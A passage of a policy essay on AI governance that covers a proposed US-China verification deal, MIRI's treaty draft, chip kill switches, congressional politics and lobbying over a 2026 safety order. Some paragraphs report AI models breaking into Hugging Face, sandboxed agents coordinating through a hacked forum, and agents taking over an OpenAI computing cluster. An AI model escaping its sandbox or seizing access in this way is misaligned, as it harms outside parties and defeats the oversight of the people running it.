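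Marsh would have started with a modest agreement. The two countries would tell each other about their progress in AI and let inspectors into their largest data centres, without limiting what anyone trained. Inspectors would get practice, and each government would learn, while little was at stake, whether the other kept its word. The Geneva talks could have begun with a trial at one data centre in each country. China might have refused, but the US would then have learned something about China's intentions.

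In the scenario, Congress passes only minor rules before the deal. Kokotajlo now regrets this and thinks the US should limit its own companies first, then invite China to match those limits. Americans want AI rules for reasons unrelated to China, and a working system at home would show Beijing what it would be agreeing to. Chinese developers also rely heavily on American advances, so a slowdown in the US would slow them as well. If he is right, Washington's failure to pass domestic rules also set back its diplomacy.

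### A stricter draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has drafted a treaty that would stop the race altogether. MIRI's leaders don't think slowing down would make it safe, because they think anyone who builds superintelligence with today's methods will probably cause human extinction.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Around 2040, if it is safe | Not until it is safe, with no target date |
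| Training new models | Allowed below a rising ceiling | Banned above 10²⁴ calculations |
| Research on better algorithms | Published and regulated | Restricted |
| Using existing models | Allowed | Allowed under monitoring |

The limit on training is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In addition to the limit on connections, *Article VII* would let inspectors restrict how fast chips calculate, how quickly they access memory and how precise their arithmetic is, to prevent the chips' use for training.

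Kokotajlo has told critics that a full halt might be better than Plan A. But one problem he sees is that a halt would make each hidden chip more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would fall further behind the legal companies every year. The same project might slowly build the most powerful AI in the world if a halt kept everyone else from advancing.

One reader responding to the AI Futures Project proposed getting around this by destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader thinks rebuilding them would take 10–20 years, so governments would have time to negotiate another treaty if the first failed. A hidden project would also struggle to replace its chips as they wore out. But the halt would be much more expensive, and it makes sense only if the world is likely to become wiser or more peaceful in the meantime.

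### Would China accept?

The argument that China would want a deal is that it is behind, so a deal that ends in a tie is better for it than a race it expects to lose. Its leaders also have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls.

Critics doubt that Beijing sees itself as losing. China leads the world in batteries, solar panels and industrial robots, and it may expect to catch up in AI too. Its leaders also may not believe that being a few months behind could be fatal. Kokotajlo accepts that either belief would give China less reason to sign an agreement, but points out that the US would want a deal more if China did catch up.

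Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes think China might agree to equality in AI but never to a permanent American lead. Plan A would give China something close to that, because both countries would have the same ceiling and American companies would have to publish their methods. That may make Washington the harder side to persuade. Mowshowitz doubts that even a wise American government could give up its lead without getting a lot in return, but notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until shortly before the parties signed them. Trump's remarks after the September summit suggest that, for now, America is at least as big an obstacle to an agreement as China.

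China could also sign the deal and cheat. Even if its secret project failed, the agreement would have slowed America down. But the ceiling would also slow Chinese companies that complied, and if inspectors found the project, America could go back to racing with far more chips. Cheating would be a poor bet for a government that believed the team's 10% estimate, but it would look better if that government thought its engineers could hide more chips or find better algorithms.

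Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments distrusted each other, and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, but their officials worked together constantly because they faced a common enemy. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in daily contact over AI. The comparison holds only if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy, and in 2026 neither behaved as if it did.

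### Who would settle disputes?

Plan A describes the inspections in great detail but includes little about how the countries would decide what to allow. In the scenario, they ban a training method when most of them consider it unsafe, with more weight given to the powerful countries. If the US and China disagreed about a method, they would have to settle it through bargaining and threats. Most treaties between equals set up some procedure for disputes, partly so that neither side has to fear that the other will act in anger.

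Kokotajlo replies that the team considered adding more structure and would welcome a better design. He thinks open research and inspections would be a big improvement even if governments had to argue about everything else. That is probably true, but before signing, a president would want to know how disputes would be resolved.

Another reader tested the plan with a scenario. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI a little smarter. The American agency in charge has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, unfair treatment and the effect of an ocean data centre on fish. By the time it asks India for details, European and American companies have copied the method. A few weeks later, tests suggest that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade several other leaders to roll back a method that everyone already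 uses. The reader concludes that governments could not slow new algorithms by more than a factor of two this way, and would do better to control chips and factories. The scenario is a fair use of the team's own technique, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 make it believable.

Other critics fear that inspection would turn into spying. If most of the economy runs on AI, equipment that monitors data centres could give governments access to nearly everything people do. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules' direct effect would probably be to raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year. His reply addresses the cost but not what a later government might do with the equipment. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with far more privacy for people's AI use and without its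 ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. Adopting both changes from the start would make the deal easier to defend.

### Better algorithms and open research

It helps to track chips only if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Critics worry that someone will publish a much more efficient way to train models, so that a small hidden cluster is enough to build dangerous AI. By one common estimate, a single H100 does about as much processing as a human brain. If so, a covert project with 1.5 million hidden chips would have the processing power of well over a million brains and would lack only the right algorithm.

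The team replies that breakthroughs of this kind have been rare. People have tried for decades to build AI that learns as efficiently as a brain, and none has succeeded. Most improvements in algorithms have also depended on large experiments, which the deal would control. This makes a sudden breakthrough unlikely in any given year. But the deal has to last for more than ten years, and by the end of it millions of expert-level AIs would be working legally.

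Publishing research could make the problem worse. One critic argues that AI advanced so quickly because researchers gave their ideas away, as Google did in 2017 when it published the design behind today's chatbots. The critic wants AI research kept secret instead, following the American model for radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with security clearances would learn about new methods, and sharing them would be a crime. The US and China would each place officials inside the other's laboratories.

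Secrecy also has a weakness. If inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it without the public knowing. Kokotajlo also worries that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, supports open research, arguing that it could help people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

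The team first hoped that publication would also slow research, because companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries they had to give away. But a company can profit from being first even if its rivals copy it a month later, and publishing may attract good researchers. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the plan, has since accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. Regulators would therefore have to decide which discoveries are too dangerous to pursue, and this is the least detailed part of the plan.

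A compromise would be for companies to publish their safety tests, the values they train into their models and their general training method, but show only inspectors the details that make training cheaper. The public could still find out if a chatbot was biased or a company was reckless, and people running a hidden project would learn less from what was published. Inspectors from rival countries would still take those details home, so the compromise would protect better against small groups than against governments.

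### If the deal breaks down

Arms control treaties can last for decades, but most eventually end. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for most of three decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years after it took effect.

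According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the team estimates a 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the deal would have a 72% chance of surviving five years and a 27% chance of surviving twenty. This risk is the main reason Plan A keeps moving towards superintelligence instead of waiting for a century, and it is a serious problem for MIRI's draft.

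AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could help a treaty last. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to be used against it, whereas Kokotajlo thinks a country racing to superintelligence would more likely than not lose control of what it built. A leader who shared his view would have a selfish reason to keep the deal, even if the other side cheated a little.

If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had been no deal. Companies would have spent years building data centres for customers, and they could quickly switch the chips in them to research. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls these extra chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo's rough rule is that a hundred times more computing power makes research about ten times faster. If computing power grew that much during the deal, a step from fully automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year before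 the deal would take about five weeks after the collapse.

The team proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country would have a switch that could disable the other's new chips. If the two governments didn't trust the switches, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each side could easily seize the other's data centres, so the owners would probably wreck their own chips first. That would leave both countries with roughly what they had before the deal, without a missile strike.

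The switch might prevent a war over AI, but it would also let either leader cripple the other's economy during a quarrel about something else, such as Taiwan. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about what it means. A leader might therefore misread the danger and press the switch by mistake. A leader might also press it to gain an advantage if the other country depended more on AI.

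A cap on chips would avoid much of this danger. Governments would let research on algorithms continue but severely limit the supply of new chips, so far fewer chips would be available for rapid AI development if the deal failed. One person who helped produce the scenario thinks this could gain 15–30 years. The economy would grow more slowly, and hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge research, and a member of the team ranks this version among about five plans that could compete with the team's own.

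## Could Washington have done more, given the politics?

Washington could have done a good deal more, though not everything forecasters now recommend. A sceptic can fairly object that there is no point saying the government "should" have adopted a policy that had no chance of passing, but this excuses some decision-makers more than others. Trump's dislike of regulation limited what a senator or a White House aide could achieve. It doesn't excuse Trump, who could have decided differently.

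The obstacles also varied with the policy. Some proposals needed only money, some a president's signature, and some a new law.

### Money and signatures

Congress could have funded a bigger testing office through the annual spending bills that keep the government running, without passing a separate law. Matching the British institute would have cost less than $100 million a year. A think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration recommended a similar sum, which suggests that the main obstacle was inattention.

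Presidents could also do a lot without Congress. In November 2026 Trump restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips by regulation, without waiting for the Senate to pass the House's bill. Biden or Trump could have tried this years earlier. A president can also start talks with China or order agencies to draft a scale for jailbreaks.

The next president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Voluntary promises are weaker still. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an essay critical of the industry, describes a check on whether 16 companies had kept their safety commitments to the Biden White House. Two years later, the companies scored 52% on average, and 11 scored zero on securing their model weights.

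### The fight over state laws

New laws were much harder to pass. Biden never had the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills, and from 2023 Republicans controlled the House. In 2025 Republicans held both chambers, and the main AI fight in Congress was over whether to stop states from regulating the technology.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly lost, so the opposition was weaker than the count suggests. Supporters of preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law, tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, abandoned that attempt in December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows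 the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. The opponents included child-safety groups, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and people worried about AI disasters.

These votes show that Congress would not leave AI unregulated at every level. They don't show that it would have passed strong federal rules, because members of such a broad coalition can oppose the same proposal and still disagree about which rules to adopt.

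A bargain may have been possible, though. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that with earlier technologies Congress rarely overrode state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, and usually acted when an industry feared many state rules more than one national rule. Carmakers, for example, opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes in the early 1960s, then asked for national standards when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own.

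AI companies were approaching that point in 2025. Cruz and Scalise could have offered them a single national rulebook in return for safety reports and audits, but their opening offer gave the other side almost nothing. Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of such a deal in June 2026, about a year after the Senate vote. An earlier draft might still have failed. Fu and Phillips-Robins found in September 2025 that state laws had not yet clashed as feared, so the companies had less reason to compromise.

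When Congress would not override the states, Trump tried to do it by executive order. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. But the administration has been selective in opposing state regulation. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek it.

### The calls that stopped an order

The clearest case of lobbying came that same month. After Mythos appeared, officials spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could voluntarily give the government their best models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on Thursday, May 21, but Trump called it off a few hours before.

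David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's sources also credited the three men with stopping the order. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had reportedly said a few days earlier that he would not oppose it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Musk denied playing any part. He said he had spoken to Trump after the decision and did not know what the order contained, according to Enikos' *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the Washington Post's.

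The industry was divided over the order. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the review from 90 days to 14. The people who called Trump before he pulled the order may also have been telling him what he wanted to hear, since one source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation".

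Trump signed the June order 12 days later, with a review of up to 30 days. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how else the text had changed. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The lobbying seems to have delayed the order by less than two weeks and perhaps shortened the review period by two-thirds. The delay probably made no difference to the Fable shutdown. The June order gave agencies about 60 days to design the system, so if Trump had signed an order on May 21 with the same schedule, the system would have been ready around July 20, well after Fable's release.

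Sacks's fear was reasonable, but blocking the order did not prevent what he feared. The White House was already stopping Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and in June it took Fable offline under a different law.

### What voters wanted

Public opinion did not prevent Washington from doing more. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, so the poll's wording may have raised these numbers. But other polls also show support for regulation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites figures showing that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The same figures show that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly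 and 2% too slowly.

Politicians could ignore these majorities because few people voted on the issue. At the end of 2025, fewer than one American in a hundred named technology as the country's top problem. A senator who opposed testing risked little at the polls, while one who supported it might face an industry with plenty of money to spend on campaigns. Wiblin guesses that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the Republicans' defeat in November 2026, but NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributes the result to the cost of living and perceived corruption.

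### Two shocks

Wiblin says two events in the summer of 2026 did more than anything else to build support in Congress. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing whether the models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI's training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* describes thousands of agents that were supposed to have no internet access coordinating through a discussion forum they had hacked.

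Hugging Face did not ask for regulation after a breach that OpenAI said one of its models had caused. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the breach proved that companies could not solve AI safety in secret, and called for every defender to have broad access to AI (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

The second shock came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers had left AI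 companies with similar warnings before, but this time a senior colleague agreed in public, and Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out four days later.

The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump and company leaders signed on September 29. Zuckerberg, who had helped to stop the May order, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then reportedly drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord provided for outside audits, which went further than anything the industry would have offered in May, but it may also have been an attempt to head off something stricter.

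### What was possible before that summer

Hindsight makes some proposals look easier than they were. This table gives a rough judgement of the main ones:

| Alternative | What it needed | Feasible before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A testing office the size of Britain's | Money | Yes, from 2023 |
| Limits on Chinese use of rented chips | A regulation | Yes, from 2023 |
| A select committee on AGI | A vote of both houses | Yes, but few members wanted one |
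| Keeping Biden's reporting duties | A president's decision | Yes, but Trump had promised to repeal them |
| Federal safety rules in exchange for preemption | A new law | Possibly, from mid-2025 |
| A waiting period for new models | A new law | Very unlikely |
| Verified limits agreed with China | Two willing governments | No |

A waiting period is the clearest case of a policy that looks feasible only now. In 2025 no frontier company was asking for one, and Trump would have vetoed it. Congress could have held hearings on the idea or drafted a bill, but that is a much milder criticism than saying it should have passed the law.

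By contrast, Congress can set up a select committee without the president's approval, and its members could have studied the subject before they had to vote on it.

### The new Congress

The politics change again in January 2027, when the new Congress takes office. Wiblin counted at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The House total has since reached 260, with two Louisiana races going to runoffs on December 12 (CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). Republicans are favoured in both. A late win in Alaska settled the Senate at 56 to 44 (CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026)).

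If every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

It should be possible to find four Republican senators. Wiblin names three who have pushed for action on AI: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it takes a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about a sixth of the House's. It would have been harder still in the outgoing Senate, where it would have taken 20 Republican senators.

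Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Wiblin sees four ways to make progress without overriding his veto.

The first is to pass measures so popular in both parties that the president wouldn't veto them or Congress would override the veto. Wiblin's examples are tighter chip controls and a rule that companies must protect their model weights from China before they train more powerful models. Protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports might also qualify. If companies can't keep out Chinese intelligence without government help, the rule on weights would stop them from training more powerful models until they got that help, and some of the rule's supporters might then change their minds.

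Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that the president would find hard to veto, such as the 12 that fund the government each year. Wiblin would use them to pay for a much larger CAISI. This approach suits a budget increase better than a controversial rule. Opponents of state AI laws tried it twice in 2025 and failed both times. Trump also vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, although Congress overrode him.

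The Senate can question or reject nominees for posts that deal with AI, though Wiblin considers this the least important route. Both houses can also hold hearings, which no president can veto. Wiblin wants company staff to testify under oath about how AI agents took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, what models the companies are training, and whether they have left embarrassing safety test results unpublished. Hearings are probably the quickest way to make up for the lack of a select committee. But AI hearings will have to compete for time with other investigations Democrats have already signalled, including those into the Justice Department and the Trump family's businesses.

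Wiblin considers it essential to slow AI research down, and none of this would do that. He wants California to step in until Congress can, and guesses that a law to slow research will pass only after another shock at least as alarming as the July attack.

### Prepare for the next crisis, or act before it?

Wiblin advises writing the laws for that moment now. If lawmakers will soon be ten or a hundred times more willing to act, a good draft that is ready by then could achieve more than years of lobbying beforehand. The AI Futures Project's Plan A serves a similar purpose. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls it a floor, a minimum standard voters can use to judge any politician's proposal. But Plan A is a scenario, so somebody still has to turn it into legal text.

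Dean Ball defends waiting as a matter of principle. He told Wiblin in an interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with officials responding to needs the public feels. Acting early also means guessing, and some guesses go out of date, as Biden's reporting threshold did.

The case for acting before a crisis is that laws written in a panic tend to be crude. Wiblin expects that after a bad enough incident, voters may want AI companies punished, most legislators will know little about the subject, and the winning slogan will be something like "ban superintelligence". The Fable directive was a small example of frightened officials acting without a plan.

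Past crises have sometimes produced good law. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules. Accidents also helped bring about modern nuclear regulation, but slowly. The Fermi reactor in Michigan partially melted down in 1966, and Congress did not pass the law creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 1974. If AI can take over AI research in 2027, an eight-year delay would be far too long.

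A crisis big enough to change the politics may also never come. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply that a major AI disaster by 2035 is less likely than not, so a plan that depends on one would probably not have started by then. Smaller shocks can move opinion, as the July attack did, but so far they have led to a voluntary accord and several unfinished bills.

Congress should therefore pass what it can now rather than wait for a crisis. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and money for testing would all make a later emergency law less crude, because the government would already have staff who understood the models and a record of what had gone wrong. Harsher powers, such as the power to halt a company's training, probably have to wait for a shock, but they can be drafted now. They should expire, perhaps a year after taking effect, so that Congress would have to vote again once the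 panic had passed.
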